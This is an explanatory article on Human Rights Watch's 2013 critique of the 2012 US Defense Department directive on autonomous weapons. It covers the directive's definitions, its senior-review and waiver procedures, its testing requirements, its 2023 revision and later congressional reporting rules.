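# Human Rights Watch's 2013 critique of the US directive on autonomous weapons

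## The 2012 directive and the critique published five months later

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs how the United States military develops and uses weapons that can select and attack targets with little or no further human input. The original version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), is 15 pages long and was the first policy on such weapons that any country had announced. The Pentagon has since revised it, most recently in January 2023 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

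In April 2013 the international advocacy group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a nine-page assessment of the directive, *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*. Both organisations wanted a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. The review mixed praise with objections, and much of both depends on what each side meant by an autonomous weapon.

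### From "Losing Humanity" to the campaign launch

The same two organisations had published on the subject before the Pentagon did. On 19 November 2012 they released *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report on weapons that could select and engage targets without human intervention. *Losing Humanity* said that such weapons did not yet exist, but that some military and robotics experts expected them within 20 to 30 years.

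Human Rights Watch's main argument was legal. The laws of war require attackers to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and the group held that both tasks need human judgment. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, for instance, a soldier has to understand the intentions behind a person's actions, which the group believed a robot could not do. It also argued that a dictator could turn robots on a population without fear of mutiny, because they have no compassion to hold them back, and that leaders who risk no troops of their own may go to war more readily. It was also unclear whom a court could hold responsible for an unlawful killing, since the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer all seemed poor candidates and nobody can punish a robot.

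They therefore called for a treaty and national laws prohibiting the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. They also asked states to review, from the start of its development, any technology that could lead to such weapons, and asked roboticists to write a professional code of conduct. In a release from Human Rights Watch (2012), Steve Goose, who directed the organisation's Arms Division, explained the urgency by arguing that the more states invested in the technology, the harder they would find it to give up. The division had a precedent in mind, having worked for the 1995 protocol that pre-emptively banned blinding laser weapons.

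Two days later, on 21 November, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the directive. It seems unlikely that the directive was a direct reply to the report, because two days is very little time to draft and clear a policy that assigns duties to ten sets of officials. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, wrote that month on the blog Duck of Minerva that the Pentagon's approach looked "calculated to preempt" the report's main argument, but later in the same post she doubted that this was its purpose.

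The 2013 critique followed on 15 April. The next day Human Rights Watch publicly called for the United States to strengthen its temporary restrictions and make them permanent, and for all other nations to adopt a moratorium immediately. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London on 23 April. Seven non-governmental organisations had founded the coalition in New York the previous October, with Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator, and 60 representatives of 33 organisations met on the eve of the launch to plan strategy. The campaign's launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), listed only two papers for further reading, *Losing Humanity* and the 2013 critique. The critique is therefore best read as a campaign document, though a careful one, by people who had already decided to support a ban.

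*Losing Humanity* had called fully autonomous weapons "incapable" of meeting the standards of the laws of war. In its release for the launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) softened this finding, saying the weapons were "unlikely" to meet those standards and limiting the claim to the most common battlefield environments of the day.

### Two vocabularies for autonomy

The Pentagon's definitions depend on what a human operator does, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is. The glossary defines selecting a target as deciding that the weapon will engage a particular target or group of targets. Steering itself around bad weather does not make a missile autonomous in this sense, however advanced its software. Gregory Allen discussed the threshold in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Washington research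 institute CSIS. He wrote that a weapon must be able to "select and engage targets", which it can do without any machine learning.

*Losing Humanity* used a different set of terms, common in robotics, that describe the human's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. The 2013 critique paired the two sets roughly as follows.

| Term in the 2012 directive | Definition in the directive | Nearest term in *Losing Humanity* |
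|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Once activated, "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected | Human-in-the-loop weapon: selects targets and delivers force only on a human command |
| Human-supervised autonomous weapon system | Can select and engage targets itself, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement before damage reaches unacceptable levels | Human-on-the-loop weapon: acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it |
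| Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator; includes the human-supervised kind | Human-out-of-the-loop weapon: acts without any human input or interaction |

The two sets of terms match only loosely, especially in the bottom row. The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers every human-supervised weapon. Human Rights Watch and the clinic used "fully autonomous weapon" for any out-of-the-loop weapon, and for any on-the-loop weapon with so little supervision that the human is out of the loop in practice. A well-supervised defensive gun is therefore an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition but not a fully autonomous weapon under theirs. The directive has no category for weapons whose supervision is only nominal.

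The 2013 critique's description of semi-autonomous weapons, in the top row, has a smaller flaw. It includes weapons that engage specific targets or "types of targets" chosen by an operator, while the directive uses the narrower phrase "specific target groups". The difference matters for a weapon such as the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area for hours, waits for a signal that matches its library of enemy radars and then dives on the source. Its operator has chosen a type of target but does not know which radar it will hit. The Harpy could therefore count as semi-autonomous under the critique's paraphrase, but it is autonomous under the directive. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) likewise counted it among the few existing weapons with a human fully out of the loop. The Harpy dates from the early 1990s, which is also hard to reconcile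 with the critics' statement that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

The Pentagon's line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends partly on how crews use them. The glossary counts "fire and forget" missiles, which lock on to a target only after launch, as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the intended targets when it switches on. A pilot who fires such a missile at a chosen group of enemy aircraft is using a semi-autonomous weapon, though nobody can call the missile back. Noah Tan observed in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) that some weapons can now run fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

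Both schemes classify weapons by whether humans select the targets and whether humans can intervene. They differ in where they draw their outer boundaries and in whether nominal supervision counts. Carpenter's explanation of the difference, that Human Rights Watch used the first criterion and the Pentagon the second, does not quite match the texts.

In its 2013 critique, Human Rights Watch credited the directive with a basic requirement that a human be "in the loop" for decisions to use lethal force, but that phrase does not appear in the directive. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the omission was intentional. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it does not define, and a commander can exercise judgment by authorising a weapon's use without approving each shot. The revision kept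 the definition of an autonomous weapon system but dropped "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted.

### The three uses in paragraph 4.c

The directive covers every stage from design to use in the field. It excludes cyber operations, unarmed drones, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as laser-guided ones. Paragraph 4.c lists three uses for which covered weapons may go through the Pentagon's ordinary procurement process. Any other use needs a senior review, in which top officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary can waive most of this review. Because the rules depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, the same hardware may need a senior review for one use but not for another.

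The first permitted use, which is the broadest, allows semi-autonomous weapons to apply any kind of force, including lethal force. The armed drones of 2013 belong in this category. As Scharre and Horowitz stressed, a person flies them remotely and controls every use of their weapons. If the communications link to an unmanned craft weakens or fails, the directive forbids its semi-autonomous weapons from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. Without that rule, a drone could become an autonomous weapon when its operator lost contact with it. Oddly, the directive covers the armed drone but excludes a laser-guided missile that an operator steers from the drone.

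The second use is defence against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle. Human-supervised autonomous weapons may select and engage targets to protect manned installations or manned platforms such as ships, but they may not select humans as targets. The 2012 wording does not cover the defence of a ship with no crew. The standard example of such a weapon is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has deployed since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, Horowitz explained. When more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode, and the gun selects and fires on threats faster than any human could. Ships in the Red Sea have used it in recent years against missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi forces.

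Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had fielded or were developing weapons of this sort. They conceded that engagements can happen so fast that a supervisor may be unable to prevent a mistaken one and can only stop the system from making more mistakes.

The third use covers autonomous weapons with no supervision requirement, provided that the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic (it does not work by impact or blast) and the target is materiel (equipment, not people). The directive gives "some forms of electronic attack" as its example. A device that detects an enemy radar and jams it unaided fits. The qualifier "some" is needed because the glossary's definition of electronic attack also includes attacks on personnel and anti-radiation weapons, which home in on a radar's emissions. The Harpy attacks the same radars as the jammer but destroys them with an explosive, so an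 American equivalent would need senior review.

Carpenter summed up the policy as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men." This is a fair summary of the default uses, but Carpenter also saw its limit, since an attack on a generator may kill the dialysis patients who depend on it.

### What the critics welcomed

Human Rights Watch and the clinic gave the directive credit on three main counts, the first of which was its candour about danger. Paragraph 1.b sets out to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, which the glossary defines to include unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Human Rights Watch and the clinic took this as an acknowledgement that fully autonomous weapons could endanger civilians in many ways. That inference is reasonable but generous, because the word "civilian" does not occur in the directive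 and the passage applies equally to semi-autonomous weapons.

The critics valued the limit on lethal force most. They read the third permitted use as a prohibition on lethal force by fully autonomous weapons, and called the directive "in effect a moratorium". In their view, the prohibition was temporary and could be waived, but was otherwise consistent with the ban they wanted. They argued that if the Pentagon made it permanent and comprehensive, it would protect civilians directly and help prevent an arms race. This reading treats a list of uses that can skip senior review as a list of the only uses allowed, and later interpreters have disagreed with it on this point. The critics also welcomed the Pentagon's "stated intention" not to pursue such weapons in the near future, although the directive does not state one.

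Human Rights Watch and the clinic also agreed with the directive on a third point, its lighter rule for defensive systems. They had never meant to outlaw the Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome, but their reason differed from the Pentagon's. The directive allows such weapons because a person supervises them, they defend manned sites or craft, and they do not select people as targets. Human Rights Watch and the clinic called them "automatic" rather than autonomous, borrowing the roboticist Noel Sharkey's description of a machine that runs "a pre-programmed sequence of operations or moves in a structured environment". That test depends on the machine and its surroundings, not on the human role, as their other definitions do. It is also hard to apply to borderline cases, since Scharre and Horowitz found no clear boundary between "automatic" and "autonomous" machines. But using it meant the critics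 did not have to argue that the supervision of a gun firing faster than its operator can react is more than nominal.

Human Rights Watch considered the directive a positive step that did not resolve the moral, legal and practical problems of fully autonomous weapons. It wanted the United States to build on the directive with a permanent ban of its own and then lead other states towards a binding treaty. It objected that officials could waive the restrictions, that the policy would lapse within ten years unless renewed, and that it did not bind the CIA or any other agency outside the Defense Department. It also argued that key terms were ambiguous, that the policy appeared to permit exports, and that the testing requirements might prove unworkable and passed over some technical risks. Finally, it warned that voluntary restraint might not last once other countries deployed such weapons.

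## Approval and waivers: did the directive ban lethal autonomous weapons?

Human Rights Watch praised the directive for imposing a moratorium and objected that officials could waive it. Both points assume that the directive banned lethal autonomous weapons. If it did not, Human Rights Watch praised a restriction that did not exist, and its main objection needs restating.

### The route for a weapon outside the three uses

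Paragraph 4.d assigns the senior review to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy; the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics; and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer. All three must approve the weapon at both stages.

Enclosure 3, an annex to the Department of Defense directive, lists what the officials must ensure. Five points apply before development. The design must allow appropriate levels of human judgment and guard against failures and outsiders taking control. The weapon must also finish each engagement within the time the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. There must be a plan for testing, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. Six largely similar points apply before fielding, but the officials then need test results rather than a plan, along with working safeguards, controls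 that a trained operator can readily understand, trained crews and a full legal review.

Suppose the Army wants a drone that patrols a road behind enemy lines, recognises military vehicles and blows them up without an operator's approval. No operator has selected the vehicles, so the drone is not semi-autonomous. It is not defending a base or a ship, and its force is lethal. It therefore falls outside all three uses.

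The Army can do a lot of work before the first review. Michael Horowitz of the Pentagon told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* reported the briefing. Before formal development begins, the Army must submit the drone to the three officials. They would ask, for example, whether the drone stops searching for targets when its allotted time runs out, and whether the Army plans to test it against an enemy who fights back. If all three approve, development goes ahead, and the Army returns with its evidence for a second review before it fields the drone. A refusal by any of the three at either stage stops the drone.

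If war breaks out before the drone is ready, the three officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver under Section 2 of Enclosure 3, which allows such requests in cases of "urgent military operational need". The waiver can cover nine of the eleven points, leaving only the two legal reviews. The directive does not define the quoted phrase, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require anyone to complete the skipped checks later.

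The directive is less clear about whether the Deputy Secretary could also waive the three officials' approval. The waiver applies to "the requirements outlined in section 1" of the enclosure, which opens by restating the need for approval. But paragraph 4.d imposes the same requirement separately, and the waiver clause does not mention that paragraph. In 2012 the question mattered little in practice, because the officials who would request the waiver were the ones whose approval the Army needed.

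### The critics' two loopholes

In 2013, Human Rights Watch and the clinic counted two waivers in the directive. They treated paragraph 4.d as the first, since it lets officials override what the groups took to be the default ban. They called the second, the urgent-need waiver, a "loophole within this loophole" and warned that officials could interpret "urgent military operational need" broadly. If officials used that waiver, they wrote, only the legal review would remain mandatory.

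They were right that the phrase is open-ended, but the last claim probably goes too far. The waiver covers only section 1 of Enclosure 3. Paragraph 4.a and Enclosure 2, which the waiver clause does not list, separately require rigorous testing of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. So it seems that a waiver would free the three officials from confirming that the drone had passed adequate tests, but the Army would still have to test it. This is an inference from the wording, and the Pentagon could read the clause more broadly, since an emergency waiver that left all the testing in place might save little time. Even on the narrower reading, the testing requirement is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because an army rushing a weapon to the front has less reason to test it thoroughly if no senior official will check.

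### Moratorium or licence?

No sentence in the directive forbids lethal autonomous weapons outright. Paragraph 4.c lists what weapons "may be used" for, and paragraph 4.d sets a stricter approval procedure for everything else. The wording therefore gives little support to the idea that paragraph 4.d waives a ban.

The critics' reading has some merit. Enclosure 4 requires the commanders of US forces in the field to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the three uses "without specific approval". The Army therefore may not use the hypothetical drone until the three officials approve it, a restriction that ordinary weapons do not face. But the directive is better described as a licensing rule than as a moratorium, because a moratorium suspends an activity for a period, whereas the Army may apply for approval at any time and the officials may grant it.

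Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, wrote in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that Human Rights Watch had "mischaracterized" the policy by calling it the world's first moratorium on such weapons. Kahn was right about that, but went too far in adding that the policy placed no restrictions on development or use. Kahn also thought the misreading had helped create the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It may have helped publicize the campaign, which had formed a month before the directive came out.

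Some critics of autonomous weapons never read the directive as a moratorium. Six days after Carter signed it, Mark Gubrud assessed it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another group that wanted a ban. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), Gubrud described the directive as, at first glance, a "stony rejection" of the call for a ban, and thought it was written on the presumption that the United States would build and use autonomous weapons. Gubrud wrote that lethal autonomous weapons that target people were "not ruled out", and took the separate guidelines for approving them as a sign that approval "would not be extraordinary".

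Gubrud's evidence for the presumption is weak. It includes an order that commanders "shall" use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in accordance with the directive, but that order regulates how they use such weapons and doesn't require them to acquire more. A checklist shows that the Pentagon expected applications, but not that it expected to grant them. Gubrud also counts three under secretaries among the approving officials, but the directive lists two.

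His point about semi-autonomous weapons is stronger. He wrote that the policy "basically green-lights" them for all targets, lethal force included. Suppose the Army redesigns its drone so that it still finds, identifies and ranks the vehicles, but waits for an operator to tap one on a screen. The drone is now semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review and therefore no waiver. The directive also sets no minimum time for the operator to think before tapping.

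Manufacturers have reason to build weapons this way. Noah Tan's article in Just Security cites the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets themselves and coordinate as a swarm. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator must still decide whether the drone engages, which would make it semi-autonomous. Human Rights Watch and the clinic limited their paper to fully autonomous weapons, so they largely missed this way of avoiding the senior review.

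Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who also rejected the idea of a ban, thought much better of the policy than Gubrud did. Allen's 2022 commentary for CSIS called the senior review "incredibly rigorous", because an applicant has to satisfy three of the Pentagon's most senior officials on all eleven points. He said perhaps the strongest proof of its rigor was that no part of the department had even tried to pass it.

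That fact has other possible explanations. The services may have had no suitable weapon ready, or they may have believed that the policy forbade one. Allen gave evidence of such a belief. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy gave his office no authority "to have a human out of the loop". Two months later General Mike Murray, who ran Army Futures Command, said that a human had to take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human, a limit he described as "well within our current policies". Neither requirement exists, and the directive exempts some defensive systems in Pelini's field from senior review. Kahn also reported that some Pentagon leaders had treated the review as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous weapons. The critics therefore misread the text, but the directive may have worked much like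 a moratorium for some officers.

Horowitz settled the official interpretation at the January 2023 briefing when he said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The Congressional Research Service takes the same view in its 2026 primer. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2023 that the revised directive did not absolutely prohibit any autonomous weapon, and that the revision had kept the basic structure and substance of the original. Those two findings are hard to reconcile with its earlier claim of a moratorium.

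If Gubrud, Allen and Horowitz are right that the directive did not ban lethal autonomous weapons, paragraph 4.d is not a loophole. The critics' underlying complaint still holds, and is in one respect stronger, because on their reading officials needed only to approve such weapons, not lift a prohibition as the critics had feared. The objection to the urgent-need waiver applies whether the directive imposed a moratorium or only required approval, since one official can largely suspend the rule for a reason it leaves undefined.

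### What is known about actual reviews

For most of the directive's first decade, the Pentagon was fairly open about the senior review. In March 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo" one. The Congressional Research Service's primer reported that year, and again in November 2022, that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. Breaking Defense pointed out that the 2019 statement could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or that any that did had received a waiver.

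The Pentagon became less forthcoming after it revised the directive in January 2023. Five days after the new version took effect, campaigners at a briefing asked whether any weapons systems had undergone review, and an official declined to comment "on individual weapons systems". The question had not been about a particular weapon, and the Pentagon had answered it in 2019. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) recorded several more refusals that summer and autumn, none with a stated reason. Bajak's *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (2023) reported that in November a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal assessment.

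The closest thing to a disclosure came in August 2023, when an unnamed defence official specialising in autonomy and AI told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process," and added that the details were classified. The remark suggests that at least one weapon had entered the review, though it could also refer to preliminary discussions. The official did not identify a weapon or a result.

There is no public evidence on how strict the senior review is in practice, or on whether the Deputy Secretary has ever waived it. The March 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service primer no longer contains the sentence saying that no weapon had gone through the review, and it notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons or is developing them. Tan wrote in July 2026 that there had been no reports of the United States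 deploying offensive fully autonomous weapons, but that the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so. In a public dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, however, the department is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model in such weapons.

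### The 2023 version of the route

The 2023 revision kept the two-stage approval but changed who takes part, what they check and how the waiver works.

| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
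| Approval before fielding | The same three officials | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman |
| Points to check | Five before development, six before fielding | Seven at each stage |
| Who may request a waiver | The three approving officials | Any one of the four officials above |
| What the waiver can lift | The requirements in section 1 of Enclosure 3, except the legal review | The whole review section and the approval requirement itself |

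The personnel changes mostly reflect a 2018 reorganisation that split one under secretary's office in two. A new flow chart takes programme managers through the exemptions. For any weapon that fails the review, it ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." A new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, made up of government employees and serving officers, supports the reviewers and advises the services on whether a weapon needs review. The Pentagon's procurement guidance must now require a service to document any decision that a weapon does not need review. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings take it outside the original approval.

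Several amendments make the route stricter. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes now needs senior review unless another exemption applies, so the Army could not avoid review by adding a tap-to-confirm setting to its drone while keeping the autonomous one. The Department of Defense also defined a "specific target group" for the first time. The term covers a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank, so an operator cannot make the drone semi-autonomous by telling it to attack every vehicle of a certain type. Tan found that the definition leaves unclear whether a swarm of drones sent against a formation may hunt the tanks one by one if they have scattered by the time the drones arrive.

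Other amendments widen the exemptions. Supervised autonomous weapons may now defend an installation from a distance as part of a network, and they may protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. In both cases they may select only equipment as targets. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" was "doing a ton of work" in the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. He imagined a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon that wanders near enemy tanks and may fight them, although the tanks have people inside. The exemption is probably not quite that broad, because an operator must be able to stop the engagement. Still, the directive does not limit how far such a vehicle may travel to seek out enemy forces, and the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, unlike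 the one for crewed platforms, does not require a sudden or overwhelming attack.

Paul Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive and later annotated its replacement, told Breaking Defense that the old version had not explained how to obtain a review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association likewise thought the new procedure made approval easier, and saw it as a green light for programme managers. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said it was "not a policy of self-restraint". They largely agreed on what the changes would do. An easier procedure was an improvement for the Pentagon, which worried that its own officers had mistaken the review for a ban, but not for a campaign that wanted a ban.

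Human Rights Watch listed the urgent-need waiver in 2023 among the shortcomings that the Pentagon had left in place, but the new text also made it broader. A single official can now request a waiver, which can expressly remove the need for senior approval. The invented drone could therefore reach the battlefield even if two of its three reviewers objected, as long as the third requested a waiver and the Deputy Secretary agreed. The wording is now "urgent military need", which the directive again leaves undefined. The clause also no longer exempts legal reviews from the waiver, as it did in 2012. This may matter less than it seems, because another paragraph, outside the waiver's stated scope, still requires the military services to ensure a legal review of every autonomous weapon they acquire. The general testing requirements are also outside that scope.

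### Reporting waivers to Congress

In 2023 Human Rights Watch and the clinic asked for transparent reviews and limits on waivers. Congress has since partly met the request for transparency, but only for its own members.

Section 1066 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to send the congressional defence committees an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons, with the first due at the end of 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2024), each report must list the weapons under review and those that officials have approved, rejected or granted a waiver, with dates for the approvals and waivers.

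A further provision requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. Section 1061 of the act for fiscal year 2026 added this requirement as section 130g of title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. It became law on 18 December 2025, according to the enactment note reproduced by CustomsMobile. The notice must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The full text, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, also extends the duty to "any successor directive", so the duty should still apply after the rewrite that the White House ordered in June 2026.

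The same section expanded the annual report's list of waivers to include waivers of "any legal review". Congress apparently thought such a waiver was possible, which suggests that the exception deleted from the directive in 2023 had some practical value.

The law makes it harder for the Pentagon to use the waiver without Congress finding out, and it requires an expected duration, which the directive never did. But the Pentagon can field the hypothetical drone up to 30 days before the committees hear of the waiver, and it does not need their consent. The law also does not define "urgent military need", so the Deputy Secretary still decides what counts as urgent.

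## Testing and human judgment: the standards a weapon must meet

The senior review covers only some weapons, but paragraph 4.a and Enclosure 2 of the 2012 directive set standards for all autonomous and semi-autonomous ones. Human Rights Watch and the clinic doubted that any test could show that a fully autonomous weapon was safe for civilians. They also complained that the directive never explained how much human judgment it required.

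### What the 2012 directive asked for

The Department of Defense listed eleven causes of failure in the directive's glossary, including human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The directive does not match each requirement to a cause, but most of the matches are clear in the case of the hypothetical Army drone that hunts military vehicles behind enemy lines.

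The Army must first verify and validate the drone's hardware and software, checking that engineers built it to its specification and that the specification suits the job. This is the main protection against malfunctions and coding errors. The Army must then show in realistic trials that the drone works as expected against "adaptive adversaries", enemies who change their behaviour once they see how a weapon operates. If the drone recognises trucks by their shape, an enemy may set out inflatable trucks and drape nets over the real ones, so testers need to try such tricks first. They must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which nobody designed and appears only in complicated surroundings.

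If the Army later updates the software so the drone can recognise trucks in heavy rain, it must run a regression test, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work, especially a critical safety feature. The Army must also use the test to identify any new operating state, such as a bad-weather search mode, and then test each one. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order new trials of the whole system. Without these rules, updates could gradually change a weapon after its trials until it was no longer the system that had been tested.

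Engagements have a time limit because conditions on the battlefield change. A commander who sends a drone to attack a road for the next twenty minutes has some idea of who is on it. Two hours later there may be refugees there, so a drone that runs out of time must break off the attack or ask an operator for further input.

The rules on controls address human error. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give them traceable feedback on what the system is doing, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Otherwise an operator might think a drone was only watching a road when it was about to attack. Separate requirements for safeties, anti-tamper devices and information security are meant to stop an enemy from hijacking the system.

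### The case against testing

The directive requires realistic tests, but Human Rights Watch and the clinic argued that a real battlefield is difficult to recreate, especially when enemies adapt in ways that are hard to predict. They concluded that it would be "very difficult, if not impossible" to prove in advance that a fully autonomous weapon would protect civilians, as the laws of war require, "in all circumstances".

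Both premises are sound, but the directive does not require that much proof. Enclosure 3 requires plans to establish reliability "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of a failure, so a jammer that might target the wrong radar needs less proof than a drone that might destroy the wrong truck. Paragraph 4.a comes closest to a guarantee, saying that testing and training "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. This promises predictable behaviour but does not guarantee lawful conduct in every situation.

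Taken literally, the argument would also rule out weapons that the critics accepted, since no trial can prove that a Phalanx gun will never fire on a friendly aircraft. The critics answered that automatic defences operate in structured surroundings. This suggests a better version of their argument, which is that testers can cover a larger share of the situations a weapon might face when there are fewer of them. A Phalanx has to recognise fast objects flying at a ship, while the drone has to pick out military vehicles on a road that farmers and ambulances may also use.

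Michael Horowitz, who defends the directive, drew a similar distinction in War on the Rocks, writing that it is easier to imagine demonstrating the effectiveness of a weapon that targets ships or planes than of one that must judge whether an individual is a combatant. The difficulty of testing is therefore a good reason to be much stricter about weapons that attack people, but a weak reason to ban every autonomous weapon. The critics could still object that the 2012 text doesn't attach a number to "sufficient", so it is unclear whether a drone would pass if one in every hundred trucks it destroyed was the wrong one.

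Human Rights Watch thought the directive had missed one technical danger. It wrote that even weapons that attack only equipment could harm civilians, because fights between robots are "inherently unpredictable". It took this argument from Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield, who had made it in the Guardian in December 2012. The 2013 critique does not explain how the harm would occur. One plausible way is that each machine reacts to the other's moves, and neither army can test its machine against the enemy's secret software. The directive requires a search for emergent behaviour, which covers part of this problem, but testers can only study opponents they can imitate.

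Sharkey also said that the failures in the glossary lie largely outside developers' control and "show the weakness of the whole enterprise". This goes too far, because although five of the eleven causes are enemy actions, developers are responsible for coding errors and confusing controls, and crewed aircraft have to cope with jamming too. Human Rights Watch and the clinic used the list more cautiously, as a reminder of the dangers and not as evidence of a flaw in the directive.

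### How much the law requires

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who taught law at the US Naval War College and wrote in a personal capacity, set a lower legal standard than "all circumstances". They were replying to *Losing Humanity*, not to the 2013 critique, but both of those documents depend on the claim that a machine would struggle to tell civilians from combatants.

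Critics argued that Human Rights Watch had confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether someone has used it unlawfully. A weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if it cannot be aimed solely at lawful targets in any of the circumstances it is intended for. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to hit military targets in a city reliably, so firing them at cities was unlawful. The missile itself was lawful, because Iraq could have aimed it at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an army could lawfully use a weapon that cannot recognise civilians against tanks in a remote desert, or against warships far from shipping routes.

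If this is right, testers have to show only that a weapon behaves acceptably where commanders plan to use it. Even under this argument, though, a weapon built to attack people in cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot tell fighters from civilians. A weapon without that ability must have some limit that keeps it out of populated areas, and arguably a time limit as well, since few places stay empty for long. Schmitt and Thurnher gave a road with mixed military and civilian traffic as an example of a place where using such a weapon could be unlawful. The Army's drone would therefore need to be good at recognising vehicles, even if the law allows less capable weapons in the desert.

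They also rejected the idea that machines must meet a higher legal standard than people. They responded to Human Rights Watch's point that robots cannot read intentions by noting that pilots already fire at aircraft far beyond visual range. Human perception can also fail badly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The case supports trusting instruments on altitude, but it is not much evidence that a machine can distinguish a fighter from a civilian. Their answer to that question relied partly on software that did not yet exist.

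They were more cautious about proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage. They thought software could estimate the deaths, but that judging the advantage would be "challenging" because it depends on context. Destroying a command post brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is already in disarray, even if the strike would likely kill five civilians in either case. Under the directive, commanders and operators are supposed to use human judgment in such decisions.

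### Appropriate judgment or meaningful control

Paragraph 4.a of the directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch and the clinic welcomed the mention of human judgment but asked what level was appropriate. Their example was a single operator managing a dozen supervised weapons. If each weapon attacks once a minute, the operator has an average of five seconds to check each attack and stop it if necessary.

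The directive partly answers this by defining a human-supervised weapon as one its operator can stop in time, so a weapon that acts too fast might not qualify for the lighter rules. But the definition covers the weapon's design, not the workload of a person watching twelve of them, and neither version of the directive sets a ratio of operators to weapons. The critics admitted that the standard was hard to define in 2013, but said that the Pentagon would have to define it if it pursued greater autonomy. Their example now seems plausible. Noah Tan noted in Just Security that Anduril already describes its Altius drones as cheap autonomous machines that work in teams under one person's control.

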